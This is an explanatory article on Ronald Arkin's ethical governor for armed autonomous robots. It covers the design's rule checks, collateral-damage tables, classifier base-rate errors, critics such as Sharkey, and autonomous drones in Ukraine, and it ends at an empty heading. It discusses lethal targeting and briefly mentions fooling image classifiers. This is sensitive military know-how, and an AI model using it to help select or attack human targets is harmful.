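# Ethical governors and self-correction in autonomous robots

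## What an ethical governor is and where the idea came from

An ethical governor is a component that sits between a robot's controller and its motors or weapons. It permits, changes or blocks each action the controller proposes, according to moral or legal rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known version with his students between 2006 and 2009. They meant it for armed robots that would use lethal force without human approval each time.

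Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a simple case in which a simulated drone flies a set route with orders to attack enemy troops, but only inside marked areas called kill zones. In one of these zones, it detects a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The drone's controller, which the researchers had set to attack any enemy it identified, issues a command to fire. The governor blocks the command because one of its rules prohibits attacks near cultural property, and the software counts a cemetery as cultural property. The governor also passes the reason to the planning software so that the human commander can learn of it.

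The scenario has a loose basis in fact. In July 2006 US forces in Afghanistan considered attacking a large group of Taliban fighters they were watching. According to the military's statement, which CBS News reported, they concluded that the group was in a cemetery and probably holding a funeral, and decided not to strike there and then. NBC News claimed that officers had wanted to use a Predator drone but that the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its troops may use force, had prevented them. In that account, some people wanted to fire and others had set the limits on firing. Arkin's scenario puts both roles inside one machine, in separate pieces of software.

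### From sensing to a proposed action

The separation follows from the way Arkin builds robots. A behaviour-based robot has many small programs, called behaviours, rather than a single program that reasons about everything. Each behaviour links something the robot can sense (a stimulus) to something it can do (a response). *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010), a set of course slides on Arkin's book about the design, illustrates this with a robot that stops if it detects an obstacle and otherwise drives ahead. The slides use the notation β(s) → r, which means that behaviour β turns stimulus s into response r.

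Each stimulus consists of a class p (such as obstacle, enemy soldier or civilian) and a number λ, the certainty that the robot's sensing software assigns to that class. If λ is below a preset threshold τ, the behaviour produces no response. For example, a behaviour for attacking tanks stays idle until the robot has classified something as a tank with enough certainty.

Usually several behaviours are active at once, and the robot has to combine them. The slides write this as

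ρ = C(G × B(S))

where S is the list of current stimuli, B the list of behaviours, G a list of weights, and C a coordination function that merges the weighted responses into one overall response, ρ. Suppose one behaviour pulls a ground robot north towards its goal while another, with twice the weight, pushes it east, away from a ditch. If C adds the two, the robot heads mostly east and a little north. If C picks the stronger, it heads due east. In the first case the robot moves in a direction that neither behaviour proposed. That is a good reason to check ρ itself, since behaviours that look harmless one by one could add up to a harmful action.

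Behaviours are fast, but they don't plan ahead. A hybrid robot therefore adds a slower, deliberative layer, which stores the map and the mission's goals and plans how to reach them, while the reactive layer handles whatever happens in the meantime. The behavioural controller turns what the robot senses into the proposed action ρ. Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" between these control layers and the actuators. When the governor intervenes, it warns the operator and notifies the deliberative layer, which can then replan.

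The formal requirement is that the robot's response, ρ, must never be both lethal and unethical. The governor meets this requirement by replacing an offending response with an acceptable alternative or with no response. The requirement covers only lethal responses, so it would not apply if an armed robot parked across a road and held up an ambulance.

### The steam-engine comparison

Arkin took the word "governor" from James Watt's device for steam engines. Early engines in textile mills sped up some time after a worker added coal and slowed down once the machines drew on the steam. According to *Basics of Cybernetics*, a course handout, the threads snapped at high speed and came out lumpy at low speed. Mill owners paid men to adjust the pressure by hand. In 1788 Watt fitted an engine with a device similar to one that flour millers already used. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When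 it slows under load, the weights drop and a linkage lets in more steam. When it speeds up, they rise and the linkage lets in less. *The Things We Do*, a book that traces such devices back to an ancient water clock, describes Watt's as the first feedback-control device to attract worldwide attention and use.

Arkin compares the robot's reactive layer to an engine and the ethical governor to the device that keeps it within bounds, except that here the bounds are ethical. The comparison fits because engineers can add either governor to a machine without rebuilding it. But Watt's governor continuously measures and corrects the engine's actual speed, whereas the ethical governor evaluates a proposed action before the robot carries it out. In that respect it is closer to a safety interlock, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Another component of Arkin's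 architecture uses feedback in Watt's sense, responding to harm the robot has already done.

### What the design takes from the laws of war

Arkin used rules that already bind soldiers instead of trying to give robots a general theory of right and wrong. These rules are the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, and the rules of engagement for the mission. The design needs only a handful of principles from them.

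Discrimination means distinguishing lawful targets from civilians and from fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. Armies may never target civilians under the traditional view of the morality of war, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as substantially led by international law.

Under the principle of proportionality, the harm that an attack on a lawful target does to nearby civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. Applying the principle requires some measure of that gain, and Arkin's design uses military necessity. Lawyers use the term for a broad principle about what force a legitimate military aim can justify, but in the prototype it means only how much a particular target matters to the mission, on a scale from 1 to 5.

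An attacker often knows that civilians will die. The principle of double effect, which goes back to the Middle Ages, excuses such deaths if they are not disproportionate and the attacker does not intend them, either as an end or as a means. Bombing an arms factory can therefore be permissible even when the attacker foresees that people living next to it will die, but bombing the same people to break a country's morale is not, because the attacker intends their deaths as a means to that goal.

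The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought double effect too easy on the attacker, who could foresee civilian deaths, regret them and do nothing to prevent them. His principle of double intention, from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), adds a duty to reduce the harm, even at some risk to oneself. Suppose a drone can destroy a convoy from two positions, and the expected harm to bystanders is proportionate from either. Double effect allows both, but double intention requires the drone to use the position that puts fewer bystanders at risk. This principle suits a machine because it replaces a question about the attacker's state of mind with a search through the available options. It is also easier to demand that a robot accept the added risk. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot has no need to plead self-defence and should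 value civilian lives above its own survival.

The design treats prohibitions as absolute, so no military gain can justify bombing a hospital, but proportionality involves weighing one quantity against another. Arkin and colleagues therefore describe the architecture as part deontological (based on rights and duties) and part utilitarian (based on consequences). A robot may kill only if no prohibition applies and the rules of engagement oblige it to attack. Arkin and colleagues impose the second condition partly because it makes responsibility easier to trace.

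### The four components

The governor is one of four parts that Arkin added to a hybrid robot:

- The ethical governor checks the overall response just before the robot acts, and permits, changes or blocks it.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the rules into each individual behaviour, so that unethical proposals do not arise in the first place.
- The ethical adaptor changes the robot's later behaviour after it has caused unexpected harm or drawn criticism, partly through a number called the guilt variable.
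- The responsibility advisor tells operators what they are answerable for, before the mission and whenever they override the governor.

Behavioural control is meant to keep a robot from generating unethical actions in the first place, and if it worked perfectly, the governor would have nothing to block. In their slides, Arkin and Briggs compare this to running a steam engine: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" Behavioural control is also the least developed part of the design. In a passage quoted in the slides, Arkin calls his ideas for it "initial thoughts" that need more research before general use. The drone at the cemetery was deliberately left without behavioural control, so that its controller would try to attack a funeral and the governor would have something to stop.

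### The Army project

The work began in 2006, when Arkin made a proposal to the US Army Research Office, which funds basic research. According to *Ethical Robots*, a news article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the grant was $300,000 over three years, with a survey of opinion in the first year, design in the second, and a working prototype in the third. Arkin called it "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department, and he suggested that this might reflect the department's limited enthusiasm.

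In a 2007 call for research proposals, which Arkin quotes in his book, the Army expected a human operator to keep the final decision on a target but asked researchers to consider "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention" as well. Arkin thought robots that could fire without a human decision were inevitable. His working hypothesis was that they could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

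*Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a paper by Arkin and Moshkina from the project's first year, divides the work into two questions. The survey addressed the first, "What is acceptable?" The second, "What can be done?", led to what they call an artificial conscience, a set of ethical rules built into a robot's control software. Three papers in 2008 set out the motivation, the mathematics and the architecture, and Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* followed in May 2009.

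In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) declares all the project's goals complete. He lists the governor, the responsibility advisor and the adaptor as working prototypes, but not ethical behavioural control.

These prototypes ran only in simulation, in a program called MissionLab that the group used to specify and test robot missions. MissionLab can also control physical machines, according to the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, but the ethical components never flew on a real drone. The researchers invented the weapon data and the guilt values for the demonstrations. They therefore showed that software can apply such rules when someone gives it a correct description of the situation, but they did not test whether a robot could produce that description itself.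 In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

There is no sign that the Army adopted the design. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback.

### The opinion survey

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports an online survey that ran until October 2007. The survey asked people to compare a human soldier, a robot "as an extension" of a soldier (a human authorises any lethal force) and an autonomous robot (the robot itself decides whether to use lethal force within its mission). The table gives the percentage of respondents who found each acceptable.

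| | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| Average over six military roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Taking human life, average over four situations | 68 | 56 | 33 |

Acceptance falls as control moves away from the human, and it falls most where a robot would face civilians. In the last two rows, about half of respondents accepted autonomous robots in military roles in general, but only a third did when the question mentioned killing, and 56% found it unacceptable. That figure is an average over open warfare and covert operations, at home and abroad.

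Most respondents (66%) wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, while 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. Overall, 59% said a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, though only 49% of those with policymaking experience agreed. Moshkina and Arkin infer that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. That seems a stretch, because someone can agree that a robot should refuse an unethical order and still want a human to decide which orders are unethical.

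Almost half of respondents (49%) thought guilt could be useful in a military robot, 59% thought the same of sympathy, and 75% rejected anger. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71% the robot's designer, and 41% the robot itself. Robots would make wars easier to start, according to 69% of respondents. An ethical governor can't prevent this because it acts only once a robot is already on a mission.

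None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of public opinion. Of the 430 people who gave enough answers to use, 54% had experience in robotics research, 89% were male and 55% had grown up in the United States. Nearly all of them had volunteered after seeing a notice in a magazine, a newsgroup or a conference handout, or after hearing Arkin speak. Direct emails to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon brought 13 replies. Another 87 people started the survey but answered too few questions to count, and about 37 of them stopped when they reached the questions on using soldiers and robots in war. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the results somewhat overstate acceptance. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed and limit their statistical tests to the roboticists, the group they reached best.

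## What the governor has to know before it can judge

In the cemetery demonstration, the governor blocked the attack because it had information that the soldiers were a confirmed target and were close to a cultural landmark. The software derived both facts from a simulated scene. On a real battlefield, the robot would have to work out such facts from sensors, maps and reports, and the governor could not detect whether one was wrong. In Arkin's design, a stage called evidential reasoning works out the facts before the software applies any rule.

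### From sensor data to true-or-false statements

The stage starts after the robot's perception software has labeled each object with a class p and a certainty λ. People set a separate threshold τ for each class before the mission. A commander might accept a certainty of 0.90 for tanks but demand 0.98 for enemy soldiers, because civilians look more like soldiers than like tanks. An object with λ = 0.93 would then pass as a tank but not as an enemy soldier.

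A program called the evidence generator combines these labels with the controller's proposed action, the boundaries of the mission area, and any outside intelligence that arrives over the Global Information Grid, a US military data network. It turns this information into true-or-false statements. At the cemetery these included "target within kill zone", "target is discriminated" (its certainty has passed the threshold), "target is a muster" (a gathering of soldiers) and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark". The generator posts them on an "evidence blackboard", where the rule-checking stage reads them. According to Arkin and colleagues, the software recomputes the evidence each time the controller proposes an action. If the soldiers walk out of the kill zone between two proposals, "target within kill zone" becomes false and the governor's decision can change.

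The designers also wanted outside intelligence to correct the robot's own labels, for instance when a second drone reports that a vehicle the robot labeled a tank is a tractor. In 2009 they had not chosen a method, but they expected it to be probabilistic.

Yes-or-no statements keep the rules simple but discard information. With a threshold of 0.95, targets at 0.951 and 0.999 both become "discriminated", so the rules treat them alike. Missing information is a separate problem, because the rule on cultural property blocks an attack only if the statement about a landmark is true. If the map omits the cemetery and the sensors don't recognise it, no such statement appears and the rule has no effect. So the governor stops an attack when there is doubt about the target, but not when a landmark next to it goes undetected.

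### The assumption behind the design

Arkin and colleagues openly assume that a robot will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of combat and measure how uncertain it is. In 2012 they called this "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to do better than people eventually, because computers process information faster, robots can carry more kinds of sensor, and networked forces will supply views from more positions than one person could take in.

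Those are reasons to expect more data, which should help a robot tell a tank from a lorry. It helps much less in telling apart two men who look the same from every angle and differ only in what they are about to do.

The assumption also requires λ to be calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the objects given a certainty of 0.9 should be correctly labeled. A robot that recognizes objects poorly but has calibrated certainties would seldom attack the wrong person, because it would seldom pass the threshold. It could be far less dangerous than a robot that recognizes objects better but overstates its certainty.

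### What a 95% accurate classifier does in a crowd

Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 50 are fighters and 950 are civilians. Its classifier, the program that labels each person as a fighter or a civilian, is right 95% of the time for both groups. On average, it labels 47.5 of the fighters correctly. It also labels 5% of the 950 civilians as fighters, which is another 47.5 people, so half of the people it labels as fighters are civilians.

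Because there are 19 civilians for every fighter, a working classifier flags as many civilians as fighters, even though it mislabels only a small share of civilians and correctly identifies most fighters. A program that labelled everyone a civilian would also be right 95% of the time.

In general, if a is the classifier's accuracy for both groups and b is the share of fighters in the crowd (the base rate), then the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

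ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The table keeps a at 0.95 and changes only the crowd.

| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

Suppose the threshold τ for "fighter" is 0.95, and λ is the true probability that a person is a fighter given the classifier's evidence. In the town with 50 fighters, everyone the classifier flags has λ = 0.5, because half the people flagged there are fighters. Nobody reaches the threshold, so the robot attacks no one. A classifier with more detailed evidence might give a few people a λ of 0.95 or more, and on average at most one in twenty of them would be a civilian.

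But λ may be only the classifier's score. Engineers might have measured 95% accuracy in testing and let the software attach 0.95 to every flag. Then all 95 flagged people pass, and the evidence generator marks each one as "discriminated", though on average 47.5 of them are civilians. In both cases the governor compares λ with 0.95 and can't check what λ means.

The third row of the table shows how careful testing could produce such a score. If the test images contained equal numbers of fighters and civilians, 95% of the people flagged in testing were fighters, and the score of 0.95 was accurate. In the town, only 50% of the people flagged with that score are fighters. More tests on the same images would not reveal the problem. Someone has to estimate the share of fighters before each mission and correct λ for it. Raising τ cannot replace this correction if every flag has the same score, because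 any threshold then lets through all the flags or none.

To make 95% of its flags correct in the town, while still catching 95% of the fighters, the classifier could flag only 2.5 of the 950 civilians. Its error rate for civilians would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26%.

Looking twice is an easier remedy, if the errors in the two looks are independent. Requiring two flags would then leave about 45 fighters and 2.4 civilians flagged, so 95% of the flags would be correct. However, a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle will probably still look armed a second later. Repeated looks can also do harm if the robot acts on the first flag. If errors were independent, a civilian in view for ten cycles would have a 40% chance of being flagged at least once.

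*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The town example supports that complaint, but it is equally a problem for a manufacturer who advertises a single accuracy figure.

### Sharkey's objection

The example assumes a classifier that is right 95% of the time. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, doubted that anyone could build one that separates civilians from fighters. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called for a ban on robots that choose whom to kill, arguing in part that they lack what they need to make that distinction.

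He started with the sensors, writing that cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers might show that something is a human being, but not much else. They could not pick out a civilian among insurgents or recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering. Laboratory systems could match still faces, but British teenagers were evading surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up.

A robot with better sensors would still need a definition of a civilian. A computer needs a procedure with every element specified, and Sharkey found no definition that a programmer could translate into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, while the 1977 protocol to the conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Even with a definition, he argued, a robot would lack the battlefield awareness that lets soldiers make sense of what they see. His example of what machines could do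 was the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at the radar if it isn't friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar that belongs to an anti-aircraft battery from one on top of a school.

Sharkey called Arkin's governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from systems that other people have yet to develop. He also said it has no inference engine, but the prototype did contain a program that applied logical rules to evidence. He and Arkin's group largely agreed that the governor needed perception systems that did not yet exist, but they disagreed about whether such systems ever would. Sharkey thought robots might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but that human-level discrimination might be beyond computation.

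His point about sensors is the most dated. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and some existing platforms recognise gestures of surrender. His point about definitions is also weaker now, because a modern classifier learns from labelled examples and needs no written definition. But people have to label those examples, and in a war against fighters without uniforms, a photograph of a man holding a rifle often doesn't show whether he is an insurgent, a policeman or a shepherd guarding his animals. If the labellers can't tell, they can't provide the labels the classifier needs to learn the difference.

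### Holding fire and choosing the setting

Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that is unsure should not attack. It should move or look again to raise its certainty, instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". A machine that need not defend itself can wait longer than a frightened soldier. This works only if λ is low when the robot is wrong, and in the town with the inflated scores the robot never registers doubt. A robot whose λ accurately reflected its uncertainty would never fire in that town, but its owners could make it more useful by lowering τ.

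A different reply leaves the classifier alone and restricts where the robot may fight, which in effect moves it down the table. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* mentions submarine warfare and missions against air defences, where there may be no potential targets except military ones. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in such restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged. (He still thinks it wrong, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.)

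*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* develops this reply in legal detail. It argues that the law of discrimination governs how people use weapons and rarely prohibits a weapon in itself. Regular armies at war with each other often target equipment, and an anti-tank weapon needs only to recognise tanks. If it might confuse them with heavy construction vehicles, a commander has to consider whether any are nearby. Using it may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough and no weapon that discriminates better is available.

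The same article rejects the claim that a robot would have to read minds to recognise surrender. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering has to make that intention clear. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, and a pilot can waggle the aircraft's wings. A machine can learn to recognise these signals, but they are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a machine is coming. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes five Russian soldiers near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine who never heard the armed robots that killed them. Human operators controlled those robots, but an autonomous machine could arrive just as quietly.

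Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise because they may be unable to signal anything. For these cases, the article relies on a rule from the trials after the Second World War, which judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see who has dropped his weapon, but a pilot often can't, and the law doesn't expect him to. Oddly, this standard requires less of a robot the worse its sensors are. To limit this effect, the article adds that an attacker unable to recognise incapacitated enemies must hold back unless an enemy is clearly still able to fight. Even so, it defends robots that are lawful by the standards of a distant pilot. Arkin hoped robots would spare more people than soldiers do, which would require them to see more than such a pilot can.

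### Minimally just weapons

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose to avoid most of the problem by limiting what the machine has to judge. People choose the target, and the weapon is built to recognize a short list of protected things, such as the Red Cross symbol, the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and signs of surrender. If one of these turns up unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon overrides its order and follows a failsafe instruction. Galliott and Scholz call this minimally just AI, or MinAI. They describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at the opposite, a "maximally-just" machine that reasons about everything that is ethically permissible. They argue that such reasoning gives the machine more opportunities to introduce fatal errors.

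MinAI never has to classify anyone as a fighter, so the false flags in the town example can't arise. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses a lawful attack. If it misses a real one, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile, unless the people choosing targets have become less careful because they trust the weapon to catch their errors.

An enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition depots. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime and that armies could check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. They add that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the people who chose the target did not expect, so a false symbol those people already know about won't stop the attack.

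An enemy could also try to fool the recognition software. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs with markings that resembled ordinary wear, and a classifier read every altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another team used a detector, which first has to find the sign in the picture, and it identified the altered signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz say the classifier failed partly because the researchers had cropped the images perfectly by hand. They accept that more research is needed, and they want the code and training images made public so that outsiders can test them.

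A more basic difficulty is that the weapon may be unable to detect the symbol. The red cross is designed for human eyes, but a missile may use radar or infrared sensors. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) questions whether a warhead could tell two similar vehicles apart by a painted emblem alone, and considers markings that would work across several frequencies.

Most civilians wear no emblem, so a MinAI weapon would not recognise a family asleep in a house as protected unless the house was on its list of protected places. The proposal would be worthwhile if it prevented some strikes on hospitals, schools and surrendering soldiers, as it could, but everyone else would still depend as much as before on the people who choose the targets.

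### How far weapons now choose their own targets

Weapons that select targets without a person are old. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which have existed for decades and are used by most navies. In *'A moral red line'?* (2026), an AFP report on Al-Monitor, a researcher includes even the anti-personnel mine, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Another specialist in the report says AI has added the ability to select and attack a target that nobody specified in advance.

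Much of what Ukraine used or tested in 2026 stopped short of that. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) describes an interceptor drone that the Ukrainian defence minister presented in June. The operator selects an incoming attack drone on a screen with one click, and the interceptor flies towards it, recognises it and steers into it. The minister said 95% of the process was automated, but the operator still chose the target. Shpodareva's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026) reported in September on government trials of modules that steer drones automatically onto moving ground targets. Six of seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. By October, drones on both sides could find, follow and destroy a target, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe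 IA* (2026), though Ukrainian soldiers said people still decided whether to attack.

Radio jamming is a strong reason to remove the human operator, because it can't cut the control link of a drone that doesn't use one. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that a Russian Molniya drone had attacked an important site with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) quotes him as expecting navigation, search and attack to become fully autonomous. Two days later, according to Kostenko's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026), he described mass use of the autonomous version around Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov works for one side in the war, and although a missing antenna proves that nobody was steering the drone, it doesn't show how the drone chose its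 target.

The uncertainty matters in the best-known case, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in the summer of 2026. The New York Times described the drone as fully autonomous, but Sparrow doubted this in an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He pointed out that the drone's makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks and someone had launched it towards a particular station, so people had made most of the choice. He considered an American anti-ship missile more autonomous because it compares the ships in an enemy group with stored profiles and picks the most valuable one. However autonomous the drone was, a more accurate classifier would not have saved the three people, because the drone found the kind of object it was built to find, and civilians were there too.

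None of these accounts describes an ethical governor. The closest product is a vision system for the Teal 2, a small American military drone. Ball (2023), in *AI & Computer Vision Capabilities for Teal 2 Military Drone*, reports that it can identify weapons, body poses and the infrared beacons of friendly troops at night. A governor would need this kind of information, but the system is advertised for identification, not for vetoing attacks. Armies seldom publish details of their weapon software, so a governor could be in service without any public record.

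## How the governor checks an action and weighs the harm

After the evidence generator posts its true-or-false statements on the blackboard, the governor compares them with its rules, a stage Arkin's group calls constraint application. If the attack proposed by the controller passes, the robot may fire, though perhaps with a different weapon or from a different position. If the attack doesn't pass, the robot continues its mission without firing.

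### The record for a single rule

Each constraint in the prototype is a short record. Arkin and colleagues give the example below, which stopped the attack on the funeral.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A statement that the law forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
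| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The classification field sorts constraints under headings such as discrimination and proportionality, and affects only the order in which the software processes them. The origin and the two descriptions let an operator see which law a blocked attack would have broken, but do not affect the decision. The "active" field turns a constraint on or off, so a commander can keep one library of rules and turn on those that apply to the mission. An operator's override uses the same field.

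The logical form determines whether the rule applies. It joins statements from the blackboard with words like "and", and an interpreter program checks whether the whole expression is true. Arkin and colleagues thought fairly simple logic was enough for war because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are quite clear about what they require and forbid. For healthcare, they expected to need deontic logic, a branch of logic about what someone must or may do.

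The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and any standing rules of engagement, which apply on every mission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, such as the boundaries of the kill zones. Changing a law of war in long-term memory requires special "two-key" permission.

Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, while short-term memory can also contain obligations. The robot needs an obligation before it may fire, so it could never attack anyone if its short-term memory were empty. With an empty long-term memory, however, it could attack anything its mission rules covered, including hospitals, which is a good reason to make long-term memory harder to change.

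### The order of the checks

The procedure runs only while someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force, a military need exists and a human has accepted responsibility. It then asks four questions about the proposed attack:

1. Has the target passed the certainty threshold for its class?
2. Is every active prohibition false?
3. Is at least one active obligation true?
4. Is there a way to carry out the attack that keeps the expected harm acceptable?

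The robot may fire only if all four answers are yes. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

permit = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

D means the target has passed its threshold, each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and P means the governor has found an attack with acceptable harm. A single true prohibition blocks the attack, no matter how many obligations are true.

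When a prohibition applies, the interpreter sends a message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the actuators. The permitter replaces the attack with a nonlethal action, which in the simulation means continuing along the route. The governor also reports which constraint the attack would have broken. If the target is someone the robot identified earlier who has since surrendered or been wounded, the robot reclassifies them as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

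Doing nothing is therefore the default. The prohibitions cover only attacks, so a robot can always obey all of them by holding fire, and the governor never has to choose which one to break.

An obligation in this system works more as permission to attack than as an order. The governor examines only attacks that the controller proposes, so a rule that enemy convoys must be attacked has no effect if the controller proposes nothing. Even when the controller proposes an attack, the obligation is overridden if the expected harm is too high.

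The procedure outline that Arkin's group published in 2009 has a gap at the fourth question. It goes straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", with no instruction for what to do if the search finds no acceptable attack. The accompanying text requires the robot to hold fire in that case, and Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch in their 2012 version. But a programmer who worked only from the 2009 outline could have built a robot that fires even when the search fails.

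### Searching for a less harmful attack

The collateral damage estimator handles the fourth question. It goes through the available weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them, ruling out any position that would break a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates what the designers call "carnage", which includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and the enemy. It then checks the least harmful position against a table that shows how much harm is allowed for a target of a given military necessity.

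| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The table gives no number of deaths at which "low" becomes "medium". Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits. Level 5, for the most important targets, has no limits, so only the prohibitions still protect anyone.

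The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and moves to a less effective one only if no position for the first is acceptable. Suppose a target has a necessity of 2, and "low" damage means one or two civilian deaths. The drone carries a bomb and a smaller missile.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, from the north | 0 | Rejected because it would damage a hospital |
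| Bomb, from the east | 6 | Worse than the southern position |
| Bomb, from the south | 1 | Chosen |
| Missile, from the south | 0 | Never considered |

The search stops at the bomb from the south, and one civilian probably dies. If the target's necessity were 1, the table would allow no collateral damage, so the search would reject the bomb and find the missile, which causes none. The missile is available in both cases, but the governor finds it only when the target is less important.

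The military argument for this order is that the missile is more likely to miss or to leave the target working. But the design is supposed to follow Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to reduce civilian harm even if the attacker must give something up. The search reduces harm only by comparing positions for one weapon. To reduce it further, the software would have to compare all the weapons before choosing one, and someone would have to decide how much chance of success to give up for each civilian life saved.

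### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the procedure in two simulated scenes. In both, a drone is allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The area has no high-priority targets, so every target has a military necessity of 2.

At the cemetery, the rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries and the rule about hospitals do not apply. But both conditions of the cultural property rule are met, which is enough to block the attack, so the governor does not evaluate obligations or expected harm.

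In the other scene, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. At the first check, no prohibition applies, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The governor then searches for a position from which to release a bomb. It rejects one because the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It also rejects any position where the blast would damage the flats, because the table doesn't allow that much harm for such a target. It then finds a position where the blast would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows this, so the governor permits the attack.

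The hospital and the flats both survive. A prohibition protects the hospital, and no score can override it, but the flats' protection depends on the convoy's military necessity score. If a commander raised that score to 5, the table would allow high collateral damage and the flats would lose their protection.

The people in the taxi might have survived if the search had worked differently. The drone also carried missiles. In the invented data, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb endangers them within 2,000 feet, but the missile has only a 20% chance of destroying a convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. Because the search had already found an acceptable position for the bomb, it did not go on to try the missile.

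The two scenes also treat similar laws differently. Both laws protect the site itself, but whoever encoded them wrote the cultural property rule to forbid attacks on targets near the site and the hospital rule to forbid damage to the hospital. The governor therefore forbids an attack on soldiers near a cemetery wherever the bomb would land, but it can permit an attack on a convoy near a hospital if the bomb would not damage the hospital.

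These demonstrations don't measure an error rate, and Arkin's group invented both the table and the weapon data. To find out how often the governor would allow an unlawful attack or block a lawful one, someone would have to run it on many scenes its designers didn't write and compare its decisions with those of, say, a panel of military lawyers.

### Facts for which the rules have no term

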